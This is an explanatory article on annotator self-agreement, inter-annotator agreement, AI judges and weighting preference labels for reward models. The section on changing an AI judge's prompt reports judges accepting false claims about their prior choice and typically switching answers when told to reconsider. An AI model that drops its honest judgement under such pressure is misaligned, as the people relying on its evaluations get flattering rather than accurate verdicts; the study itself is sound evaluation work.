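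*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) also finds lasting differences between annotators in entailment judgements. It divides labelling errors into parts due to the item, lasting traits of the annotator and the moment. In its illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The same annotator first accepts, then rejects, the true claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. A repeat round would count only the second case as a flip. When Chew and colleagues fitted their model to a dataset of entailment judgements, they found evidence of all these sources of error.

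### How memory and drift distort the gap

Memory inflates self-agreement, which exaggerates the gap between self-agreement and agreement between annotators. Suppose the crowdworkers in *Consistency is Key* remembered and repeated their answers on a tenth of the items. Their flip rate on the other items would then be 28.7% (25.8 / 0.9), and inconsistency could account for 86% of the disagreement instead of 77%. If they remembered 22% or 23% of their answers, the true gap would be zero. That seems like a lot to remember after two weeks and 200 items, but even a modest amount of memory can create the appearance of lasting differences.

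Drift has the opposite effect, making the gap too small. Annotators who change their standards between rounds flip more often, but they may agree with one another just as much within each round. In an extreme case, everyone might become stricter in the same way and agree more with their colleagues than with their past selves.

A team can correct for this by also comparing different people across rounds, for instance Ruth's first answers with Karim's repeat answers and vice versa. Both measures then span the same two weeks, so a shift that everyone shares affects them equally. The remaining gap between the two measures reflects differences between annotators that lasted from one round to the next. The team doesn't need to collect extra labels for this.

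The study of social influence techniques by Markiewicz and colleagues found a similar result to *Consistency is Key*, and its result very likely includes the effect of drift. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 within annotators and about 0.32 between them. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so the annotators' own inconsistency amounts to roughly 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, of the disagreement between them.

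*Consistency is Key* also reports agreement corrected for chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.04 between annotators and 0.23 within individual annotators. These values are very low compared with the raw percentages because annotators used some labels much more often than others, so their answers often matched by chance. After the correction, annotators agreed only a little with their own earlier answers and much less with each other.

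Most of the disagreement on these items could come from annotators' own inconsistency, but most of the stable opinion that remains is specific to each annotator. Even if a team averaged away the inconsistency, the annotators would still have little in common on these texts. This is less surprising given that the researchers chose the texts for being disputed and that the individual kappas vary widely around both averages.

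### Reading the two measures together

*Consistency is Key* proposes a two-by-two table for interpreting the measures and applies it to whole tasks or single items. The percentages here are the shares of the paper's 200 items that fell into each cell.

| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-agreement** | Subjective (14.5%) | Straightforward (40%) |
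| **Low self-agreement** | Ambiguous, difficult or badly annotated (36.5%) | Systematic errors or changed values (9%) |

The researchers expected few items in the bottom right cell, as the formula above implies. If two annotators agree on 90% of items, their average self-agreement must be at least 90%, unless their views have changed. They suggest that an event such as the #MeToo movement could shift a whole population's answers between rounds.

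Chance is a more likely explanation for many of the items that did end up there. Each item had only 16 repeats, one per annotator, so its self-agreement has a margin of error of about 21 points, and it can easily land in the wrong row. The table also gives no cutoff between "low" and "high", and moving the cutoff would reclassify many items.

To test the table, two postdoctoral researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Before discussion, they barely agreed on some tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. They settled their differences with a third researcher, but the final labels had no significant relationship with either measure. The paper states that the experiments failed to validate the theory.

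This failure doesn't prove the table wrong, because the experts' labels were an unreliable standard to test it against and 16 repeats per item are too few to place items accurately. But the idea itself also has a problem, because lasting differences between annotators can come from unclear instructions or gaps in knowledge as well as from values. If the guidelines don't specify whether mild swearing counts as offensive, one annotator may always count it and another never. The texts with swearing then look "subjective", although one more sentence in the guidelines would end the disagreement.

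Self-agreement and agreement between annotators are safer to use for a whole task, where random errors average out. If the gap between them is large, it is safer to ask annotators about the reasons. James warns against treating low between-annotator agreement as evidence of poor data, since it may reflect ambiguity, vague guidelines or real differences in preference. High self-agreement makes carelessness a less likely cause, but it doesn't show which of these other explanations applies.

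Most published datasets don't allow even this comparison. The 56 papers that reported self-agreement made up less than 0.07% of the archive the researchers searched in September 2022. Many papers in the archive involve no annotation, so the share among annotation studies is higher. The search would also have missed papers that describe repeats in unusual terms. Still, more than half of the 56 are about machine translation, which leaves fewer than 28 for all other tasks. The papers that gave a reason for collecting repeats usually cited quality control, and none considered that inconsistency might itself be informative.

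### Repeats or new annotators?

A team with money for a fixed number of labels can ask more people or ask the same people again. Which is better depends on whose opinion the team wants to know.

For the average opinion of a population, new annotators are better. Suppose half the population picks A on a pair with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, for an average of 70%. A team that buys ten labels will typically miss this average by the following amounts:

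| Ten labels on one pair | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Ten annotators, once each | 14 points |
| Five annotators, twice each | 16 points |
| Two annotators, five times each | 19 points |
| One annotator, ten times | 24 points |

Two things cause the error. The annotators may be an unrepresentative draw from the population, and their answers on the day may differ from their usual ones. If $v$ is the variance of choice probabilities across people, $w$ is the average variance of a single answer around the person's own choice probability, and $N$ annotators answer $k$ times each, then

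$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{\frac{v}{N} + \frac{w}{Nk}}$$

In the example, $v$ is 0.04 and $w$ is 0.17. The second term depends only on the total number of labels, $N \times k$, so it is the same however the team divides them between annotators and repeats. The first term shrinks only with more annotators. Repeats are therefore as good as new annotators only if $v$ is zero, meaning everyone has the same choice probability. Repeats are even less useful when annotators remember their earlier answers, because a remembered answer adds no information.

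The two measures of agreement show how much a team loses. For estimating the population average, a second answer from the same annotator is worth this fraction of an answer from a new one:

$$\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\text{flip rate} + 2 \times \text{gap}}$$

For the disputed items in *Consistency is Key*, the fraction is 25.8 / (25.8 + 15), or about 63%. So if a team runs a repeat round for other reasons, the answers are still useful as training data. The fraction falls to zero if annotators never change their answers, because the repeat round then adds no new information.

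Experiments in which people guess quantities show the same pattern. The average of one person's two guesses tends to be more accurate than a single guess, especially when the guesses are weeks apart, but averaging two people's guesses helps more.

For comparing AI systems, it is usually better to have a trained annotator judge new items than repeat her own judgments or give a second opinion on items someone else has judged. This holds even when new annotators are expensive to find and train, because existing annotators can judge the new items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with one rating per document and studies with two ratings per document on half as many documents. At the same cost, the studies with more documents consistently gave more stable rankings of the systems.

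*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports similar results for three datasets of emotion labels. The second additional vote on an item improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In the simulation, spreading a fixed budget evenly over the items beat concentrating it on a few at all 15 budget levels, and the difference was significant at 14 of them. The paper presents this as a finding about those datasets, not a universal rule.

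More items aren't always better, however. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the best allocation depends on the objective. A team that wants to know how opinion divides on each item needs several annotators per item.

Other people's labels are of little use for learning one person's preferences. They can suggest a first guess, but the team wants to learn where she consistently disagrees with them. To find out what she thinks of a given pair, the team has to ask her again. If she gives her usual answer 80% of the time, the majority of three answers matches it 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. The team can also use new pairs to learn her general priorities. Researchers in the kidney studies did this when they estimated each participant's weights from dozens of different choices. But the team still has to repeat pairs to find out how much of her behaviour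 a model based on such weights could ever predict.

### How many annotators are enough

If new annotators are the better choice, a team still has to decide how many to hire per item. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists developed for test scores, answers this from the reliability of a single annotator. Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Averaging over $k$ annotators leaves that part unchanged and divides the rest by $k$. If one annotator has a reliability of $R$, the average of $k$ annotators has

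$$R_k = \frac{R}{R + (1-R)/k} = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

Stanford AIMS Lab applies the same formula to test length, where doubling a benchmark from 50 to 100 questions raises its reliability from 0.80 to 0.89.

Broukhim and colleagues measured how reliability grows with the number of people rating chatbot responses. They took 100 conversations from the PRISM dataset, each with two alternative responses, and turned the responses into speech. American crowdworkers rated them from 1 to 100 on a slider, with some reading the responses and others listening. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and about nine of them had rated each response in each format.

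A single listener had a reliability of 0.31, as measured by the intraclass correlation, and the average of about nine listeners had 0.81. For readers, the figures were 0.24 and 0.74. The Spearman-Brown formula reproduces these averages and fills in the rest:

| Annotators per response | Reliability, audio | Reliability, text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
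| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 13 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Nine annotators thus reach a reliability of 0.80 for audio, but text would need about 13. These numbers are rough, because the 95% confidence interval for a single listener's reliability runs from 0.23 to 0.38, so audio might need anywhere from 7 to 14 listeners. The difference between audio and text could also be due to chance. Broukhim and colleagues note that nine ratings cost nine times as much as one and may not be worth it for every purpose.

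Nobody in this study rated the same response twice, so its single-rater figures combine lasting differences between raters with momentary variation. The distinction matters if a team can't find nine people and considers asking one person nine times. Suppose that of the 69% of variation not due to the responses themselves, 29 points come from listeners' lasting tastes and 40 from momentary variation. Nine ratings from one listener would then measure the population's view with a reliability of only 0.48 (0.31 / (0.31 + 0.29 + 0.40/9)). Even a thousand ratings from that listener would not raise the reliability above 0.52.

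A reliability of 0.80 for ratings doesn't guarantee equally reliable preferences. The figure pools all the responses, so some of the variation comes from differences between prompts. For example, both responses to an easy question may score well. A preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt, so those differences cancel out, and the difference that remains may be small. When Broukhim and colleagues used average ratings to pick a winner for each prompt, the listeners' and readers' ratings produced the same winner on only 53 of 100 prompts. They found that the format changes some preferences, but noise in the averages for close pairs probably contributes to the disagreement too.

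Some pairs also need more annotators than others. Broukhim and colleagues had AI judges rate the same responses as people and found that people agreed more when the AI ratings of the two responses in a pair were further apart. A single person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel 76% to 78% of the time on pairs with the widest gaps, compared with 49% to 52% on pairs with the narrowest. They suggest hiring two annotators for pairs with a wide gap and three for the others, which saves a third of the cost on the wide-gap pairs. A team that does this should still send a random sample of the wide-gap pairs to more people, in case annotators disagree on some of them despite the gap.

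The table below compares what a team gets from each measure and what it pays.

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | Random variation and drift in one person's answers | Lasting differences between people, and mistakes an annotator makes every time | One label per repeat, a wait of about two weeks, and some dropout |
| Between-annotator agreement | Lasting differences and inconsistency combined | How much comes from each, and biases that all annotators share | One label per additional judgement, with no wait |
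| Gap between the two | The size of lasting differences | Their cause, and which view is right | Both of the above on the same items, with several hundred repeats |
| Share of ties, where allowed | Pairs on which annotators have no preference | Whether the preferences they do state will last | No extra labels, but fewer usable preferences |

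## What consistent answers can hide

An annotator who always picks the longer response gives the same answer every time she sees a pair, so her self-agreement is 100%. If length is unrelated to quality, she picks the better response only half the time. A colleague with the same habit agrees with her on every pair, so between-annotator agreement is also 100%, and the gap between the two measures is zero. Taking a majority vote among more such annotators doesn't help, because they all pick the longer response.

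Low self-agreement does at least rule out high accuracy. As explained above, a self-agreement of 68% fits an annotator who gives her usual answer 80% of the time. If each pair has a correct answer, she is right on 80% of pairs when her usual answer is always correct and on 20% when it is always wrong. No mix of easy and hard pairs can take her outside this range. The same conversion gives a range for any level of self-agreement:

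| Self-agreement | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 68% | 20% | 80% |
| 82% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The range of possible accuracy widens as self-agreement rises, and an annotator with 100% self-agreement could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. An annotator who changes her answer on a third of repeats may be far more accurate than one who always picks the longer response. In that case, a team that kept only the more consistent annotator would keep the less accurate one.

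### Mistakes that repeats can't find

An annotator who usually picks the longer response may prefer length, or the longer responses in the dataset may just be better. A team can better tell which by testing her on pairs that experts have already labelled, as long as the shorter response is the better one in half of them. If she goes by length alone, she will get that half wrong and score 50%. If the longer response were better in 80% of the test pairs, she would score 80% and probably pass.

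Milder biases take more data to detect. Suppose an annotator is right on 90% of pairs when the longer response is better and on 70% when the shorter one is. With 50 pairs of each kind, the margin of error on that 20-point gap is about 15 points. The same method works for confident tone, bullet points or any other feature that might sway annotators. To check for a bias towards one side of the screen, the team can reverse the order of the responses, which doesn't require experts.

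An annotator may also misunderstand what she is meant to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or practical. Each can apply their own reading with perfect consistency. Repeating the items won't reveal the misunderstanding, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators and comparing groups of them.

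Differential item functioning analysis matches people from two groups who give similar ratings overall, then looks for items on which the groups still differ. Suppose nurses and programmers agree on most pairs, but on questions about bereavement the nurses prefer the comforting response and the programmers prefer the one with more facts. They may be reading "helpful" differently, in which case the instructions need to be clearer. They may also understand the word the same way but value different things, so the team still has to ask them why they chose as they did.

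Two groups of annotators can agree less with each other than among themselves. In one dataset of article summaries, three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual accuracy, fluency and relevance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, calculated Krippendorff's alpha within and between the groups. It was about 0.5 among crowdworkers on all four qualities and ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 among experts, but was never above 0.25 between the two groups. Crowdworkers' scores were also distributed similarly on all four qualities, which Haldar and Hockenmaier take as a sign that the crowdworkers did not distinguish well between the qualities. An annotator who scores every quality by her overall impression could easily do the same a month later.

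Comparing groups doesn't reveal a misreading that everyone shares. To check for one, a team can show annotators some pairs again and ask which response is more informative. If an annotator's new answers match her earlier "helpful" answers as often as her "helpful" answers match each other when that question is repeated, she is probably treating the two words as the same. The sample has to include pairs in which the more informative response is not the more supportive one, because otherwise an annotator who reads "helpful" as "supportive" would give the same answers.

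Stable answers can also depend on an item's exact wording. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 281 cases where the same person rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% of cases and by more than 30 points in another 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

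Wording may not have caused all these differences. As noted above, a standard error of 10 points per rating would make about 29% of exact repeats differ by 15 points or more, close to the total here. But only about 3% would differ by more than 30 points, so random error of that size can't explain the largest gaps, though larger errors by a few careless people could.

A team can isolate the effect of wording by repeating half its items word for word and rewording the other half. If annotators change their answers on 20% of exact repeats and 30% of reworded ones, the extra 10 points come from the wording. By the same formula as for position bias, rewording typically shifts an annotator's choice probability by about 32 points.

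Rewording also makes an item harder to recognise, which reduces the effect of memory. A team can check how much memory matters by asking annotators at the end of the session which items they recognised, then comparing how often they repeated their answers on those items and on the rest. If someone repeated her answer on 95% of the pairs she recognised and 70% of the others, 70% is probably closer to her true self-agreement. It may be somewhat too low, since people may be more likely to remember pairs with an obvious winner.

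Some mistakes persist because the annotator doesn't know enough to notice them, like the vitamin D error in Chew and colleagues' example. Only items with expert labels can expose such mistakes, and experts make mistakes too. If their labels are right 90% of the time, an annotator who is always right will match only 90% of them. A team can have two experts label every test pair and keep only the pairs they agree on, but these tend to be easier, so annotators will look more accurate than they are on the full dataset.

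### An experiment with swapped choices

Asking annotators to explain their choices seems like another good way to check whether they thought about them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a method called choice blindness. In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose between two faces, and researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

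Wu had 50 crowdworkers each judge 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For half of their choices, they then saw a page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why. On four of each worker's ten pages, the response was actually the one they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed 91%.

Thirty-nine people objected to none of their four swaps, and the other 11 made all 18 objections. Nine of the 39 described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. In some of the 91% of swaps that drew no objection, people may therefore have noticed that something was wrong and decided not to mention it, perhaps because they took it for a technical fault.

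In 42 of the 200 explanations, participants praised something that appeared only in the response they had rejected. One of them had picked a response that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" through the planet Venus. The page then showed her a response which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and she praised it for being specific and accurate. In 69 other cases, the explanation matched the response the participant had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. (AI models did this sorting, and Wu reports checking it by hand.)

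Wu's experiment tests whether people are aware of a choice they have just made, not whether they would make it again. An annotator with a firm preference might miss a swap because she is reading quickly, then pick the same response as before when she sees the pair two weeks later. Another might choose by tossing a coin but remember the result and notice every swap. Wu names the stability of preferences over time as a question for future research. A team that studies it should measure self-agreement on pairs without a swap, because swaps influenced people's later choices in earlier experiments with faces.

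The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels either. A normal labelling platform records the annotator's click, and nobody swaps it. The figure therefore can't be compared with the rates at which Wu deliberately reversed labels before training reward models. It may also be higher than it would be on clearer pairs. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests many of the pairs were close. People may be less likely to notice a swap when they barely preferred one response.

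The experiment weakens the case for relying on explanations. If about one in five people will defend a response they rejected a moment ago, a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the annotator had a reason when she chose. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, so that they can't adapt the criteria to fit their choice.

### AI judges that always agree with themselves

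Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of annotators, and high self-agreement is easy to get with an AI judge. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word, so an AI judge gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, apart from differences caused by small technical variations in how the provider runs it.

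At temperature 0, a model judge's consistent answers hide close calls. One judge may give response A a 51% probability of being better and another 99%, but both will answer A every time. At a higher temperature, the first would change its answer on about half of all repeats.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much of the variation between repeats comes from the temperature setting. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7, and eleven of them then scored a subset at temperature 0. Depending on the judge, between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores came from the temperature. The setting hardly affected how strict a judge was, since each judge's average score moved by no more than 9 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

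*Rating Roulette* shows how unreliable AI judges can be when sampling is on. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each, with identical prompts and a temperature of 0.6. The judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article in one task, and compared two chatbot conversations, with ties allowed, in another. The first two columns of figures give Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs. The last three give accuracy on the summaries against human labels, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

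| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. This means that two of its runs matched on average on 61% to 74% of the conversations. People comparing chatbot responses in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves 68% of the time, which is within that range, although the tasks differ.

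With sampling off, all three judges become perfectly consistent but no more accurate. Llama, the least consistent judge with sampling on, still gets about four summaries in ten wrong. The losses from turning sampling off, 0.2 to 0.7 points, are no larger than the usual variation between runs, though Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that doing so hurts performance. The gains from a majority vote are larger, at 1.2 to 2.5 points. A team that values accuracy over repeatability should therefore leave sampling on and take a majority vote.

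*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found an even wider gap between consistency and agreement with people. GPT-2, a very small early language model, answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored the 300 responses from 0 to 100. Two AI judges small enough to run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored every response three times on the same scale.

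| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score compared with humans | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

LLaMA repeated its answers more often than Qwen but was further from the human scores on every measure. The two judges also correlated more closely with each other (0.53) than either did with people, like the two annotators who both go by length. Controlling for length changed the correlations with people by less than 0.03, so length doesn't explain the pattern here. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, so the high repeat rates may reflect a low setting.

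The paper gives the reliability of the human scores as 0.996. This is the reliability of the average of nine raters, not of one. Turning the Spearman-Brown formula around gives the figure for a single rater:

$$R = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)R_k} = \frac{0.996}{9 - 8 \times 0.996} \approx 0.965$$

The average correlation between two raters, 0.967, confirms this. By comparison, single raters of chatbot responses in Broukhim and colleagues' study had a reliability of only 0.24 to 0.31. GPT-2's responses may have varied so much in quality that they were easy to tell apart, or the raters may have shared a more specific idea of a good answer than the judges' rubric contained. None of the nine rated a response twice, but to agree this closely with each other, they must also have been very consistent individually.

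Random error therefore can't explain the low correlations between the judges' scores and the human scores, and running the judges another hundred times wouldn't raise those correlations. Both sets of scores had almost no random error, so they would correlate at close to 1 if the judges and the people were assessing the same thing.

Sunkavalli reaches the same conclusion with stronger models and describes repetition as sharpening a biased estimate. Nine of the 12 judges reached a self-consistency reliability of 0.80 with one reading per essay, and the other three needed two. But the most lenient judge scored the essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and the strictest scored them 189 points below it. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that looked only at correlations would have missed this difference. The human scores are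 a weak standard for accuracy because they came from practice websites that don't document their raters, but the 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on them.

### What to change when an AI judge repeats a judgement

A repeat test of an AI judge has to change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording of the judge's instructions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) argues that repeating the same prompt measures only the randomness of the model's sampling. Varying the wording shows whether the judge's decisions depend on it, but a team also needs correct answers to find out how often the judge is right.

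The order of the responses is the easiest thing to change, and the result is clearer with a model judge than with people. A person's mild position bias barely affects the flip rate because the formula squares it. At temperature 0, a judge's probability of picking A in a given order is either 1 or 0, so squaring makes no difference. If the judge reverses its choice on 30 of 200 pairs after a swap, its choice depends on order for 15% of them. Counting how often it chose the first response in those 30 pairs shows whether it favours one position or has no clear preference on those pairs.

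In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges at temperature 0 and made small changes to the prompt. They introduced typing errors into five words, added three line breaks, or replaced verbs and adjectives with synonyms. They then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the responses. Their procedure compares judges with human ratings only if they stay stable under these changes. Testing 200 preference pairs with the original prompt and three altered versions, each with both response orders, takes 1,600 judgements. A team can collect these without waiting two weeks or worrying about dropout.

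Completely rewriting the instructions is more debatable. Choi and colleagues regard a full rewrite as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. But a team usually picks one reasonable wording out of many, and its conclusions shouldn't depend on that choice. When Sunkavalli rewrote the scoring guide in Portuguese, about 52 of the 55 pairs of judges kept the same order of strictness. In English, with different essays, only about 43 did. Small changes and full rewrites test different things, so a team that tries both should report the results separately.

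The surrounding conversation can also affect a judge's answers. Wu asked 15 AI judges at temperature 0 to choose between two responses and explain their choice, then calmly told them they had preferred the other one. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. For some judges, resistance depended on having their own explanation in the conversation. When DeepSeek-R1 had stated its choice without giving reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

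Open pressure changed the judges' answers far more often. When Wu told the judges that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical judge switched 91% of the time. So a judge that would repeat all its answers under an identical prompt can still change most of them when one more sentence is added. Most of these models were small or already fairly old, and stronger ones may switch less often, but a team whose judge works within longer conversations should test this.

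None of these variations reveals a bias that the judge shows under every prompt and in every order. An AI judge that always prefers the longer response would answer consistently under all of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 audit of eight AI judges, therefore measures accuracy and a preference for wordy answers separately from position effects. It also measures how much the judges' errors overlap, because a panel of judges that make the same mistakes is little better than a single judge.

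Zhu shows that a reliability coefficient calculated from a single run can't replace checking a judge's verdicts against known correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each, and Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct verdicts were known in advance. A common coefficient, which measures how well the ten points agree with one another, was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

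Comparing the judge with the correct verdicts was much more useful. Haiku gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team can see which lines to rewrite.

An AI judge's scores can also change when its provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average score shifted in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' writing appear to get much worse. One model became unavailable during the study. Users can detect these shifts by having the new version score a fixed set of items before it replaces the old one. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the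 smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100.

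## Using the results: filtering, weighting and judging a reward model

Suppose self-agreement is 68% under the protocol for 50 annotators. The team can change the task, collect more labels, train on probabilities instead of single choices, give some annotators less weight, or exclude them. The best choice depends on which pairs annotators flip on. Flips that cluster on one kind of prompt suggest unclear instructions, while flips on close pairs of every kind suggest that annotators often have no clear preference. 400 repeats are enough to compare three or four broad groups of prompts, but not individual pairs or annotators.

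### Changing the task

The latest version of the position paper *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists common causes of unstable answers and a remedy for each. If annotators read "helpful" in different ways, the team can add examples or ask separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity. If a response has both strengths and weaknesses, the instructions can state which matter more. Greetings and thanks give annotators little to judge, so the team can drop them or ask only whether the reply is acceptable.

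Clearer instructions can also raise self-agreement by replacing the question with a worse one. For example, telling annotators to pick the longer response would bring self-agreement close to 100%. A team should therefore compare the labels collected under new instructions with expert labels, as well as measuring self-agreement on repeats. To detect a rise in self-agreement from 68% to 78%, the team needs about 300 repeats under each version of the instructions, and more if many come from the same annotators.

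Allowing ties helps when annotators are indifferent. Tom, the annotator in the earlier example, is certain on 36 of 100 pairs and tosses a coin on the other 64. If he called half of those 64 a tie, 68 pairs would remain, and his self-agreement on them would rise from 68% to about 76%. The team would lose 32 choices that contained no information about his preferences. It can also train on the ties, using a target probability of 0.5.

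Annotators may also use ties to avoid hard decisions, which is why HelpSteer2-Preference doesn't allow ties. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option with no penalty, and suggest tracking how often annotators choose it. Ties need retesting too, since an annotator may call a pair equal one week and choose a winner the next.

### Training on probabilities

More labels per pair reduce the effect of any one flip, but a majority vote then discards much of what they reveal. If seven of ten answers favour A, the team can train on 0.7 instead of recording a win for A. The penalty for a pair becomes

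$$-\big[\,q\log P + (1-q)\log(1-P)\,\big]$$

where $q$ is the share of answers for A and $P$ is the reward model's probability for A. The penalty is lowest when $P$ equals $q$. For a share of 0.7, that means a reward lead of 0.85. A single label for A has no such stopping point, because the penalty keeps falling as A's lead grows, and only the other pairs hold the lead back.

Training on all ten labels separately would have the same effect as training on 0.7. The benefit comes from knowing which pairs are close. If a team knows only that average self-agreement is 68%, it could set every target to 0.8, but this would mostly shrink the score gaps between responses without improving their ranking.

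Response times are an easier clue to collect about how close a pair is, because people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares such clues only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't assume that a given number of seconds means the same thing for everyone.

The method sorts an annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero at the end. Training favours rewards that reproduce this ranking. The probability that a comparison comes next is its $e^{\text{lead}}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\text{lead}}$ over all comparisons not yet ranked. Suppose the chosen response leads by 2 in the faster of two comparisons and by 1 in the slower. The correct ranking has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. Training can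 raise this by widening the faster comparison's lead, while the imaginary comparison pushes both leads above zero. With only one real comparison in a group, the method is the same as Bradley-Terry.

In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Scrambling the response times removed the benefit. However, those times were artificial, and the test on language data used agreement between annotators instead of response times. A team should therefore try the method on its own response times before relying on it. If it works, the team can keep weak preferences in the data, whereas *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left them out.

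### Weighting annotators

A team can also multiply each annotator's contribution to the training penalty by a measure of their reliability, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. Raw self-agreement is a poor weight for preference pairs, because someone who guesses at random would still get about 0.5. Subtracting chance agreement and rescaling gives the weight $2s-1$, where $s$ is self-agreement. This weight is 0 for guessing, 0.36 for a self-agreement of 68%, 0.64 for 82% and 1 for 100%.

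With few repeats, the estimates need a correction for luck. Suppose annotators' true consistency rates average 75% and typically differ from that by about 10 points. If an annotator gives the same answer on five of ten repeats, the best estimate of her true rate is about 66%, because luck probably explains most of the shortfall. With 20 matches out of 40, the estimate would be about 58%. A weight based on the uncorrected 50% would discard her labels entirely.

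Weighting by consistency can also strengthen a bias. Suppose three of ten annotators always pick the longer response, and the other seven judge carefully but have a self-agreement of 68%. With equal weights, the three supply 30% of the total weight. With weights of $2s-1$, they supply 54% (3 / (3 + 7 × 0.36)), and the reward model mainly learns length. Before using such weights, a team should test annotators for length bias, as described earlier.

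A fair comparison between annotators also requires pairs of similar difficulty.

### Excluding annotators on a few repeats

Excluding an annotator gives her a weight of zero, so errors in measuring her consistency do more harm than they would if her weight were only reduced. If 100 annotators all have a true self-agreement of 75%, about eight of them will, by chance, repeat their earlier answer on five or fewer of ten repeated pairs. A rule that excludes anyone at or below 50% would remove those eight, although they are as reliable as the rest. The same rule would keep about 38 of every 100 annotators who guess on every pair.

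More repeats allow a stricter cutoff with fewer mistakes:

| Repeats per annotator | Exclude anyone who matches on | Annotators at 75% wrongly excluded | Guessers wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 8% | 38% |
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 10% | 13% |
| 40 | 25 or fewer | 5% | 4% |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, and repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items. For someone who judges 200 pairs, 5% is ten repeats, so meeting both recommendations requires repeating at least 7.5%. Even with 20 repeats, about one annotator in ten is misclassified. It is better to use ten repeats to decide who needs a closer look, then collect 30 more from those people.

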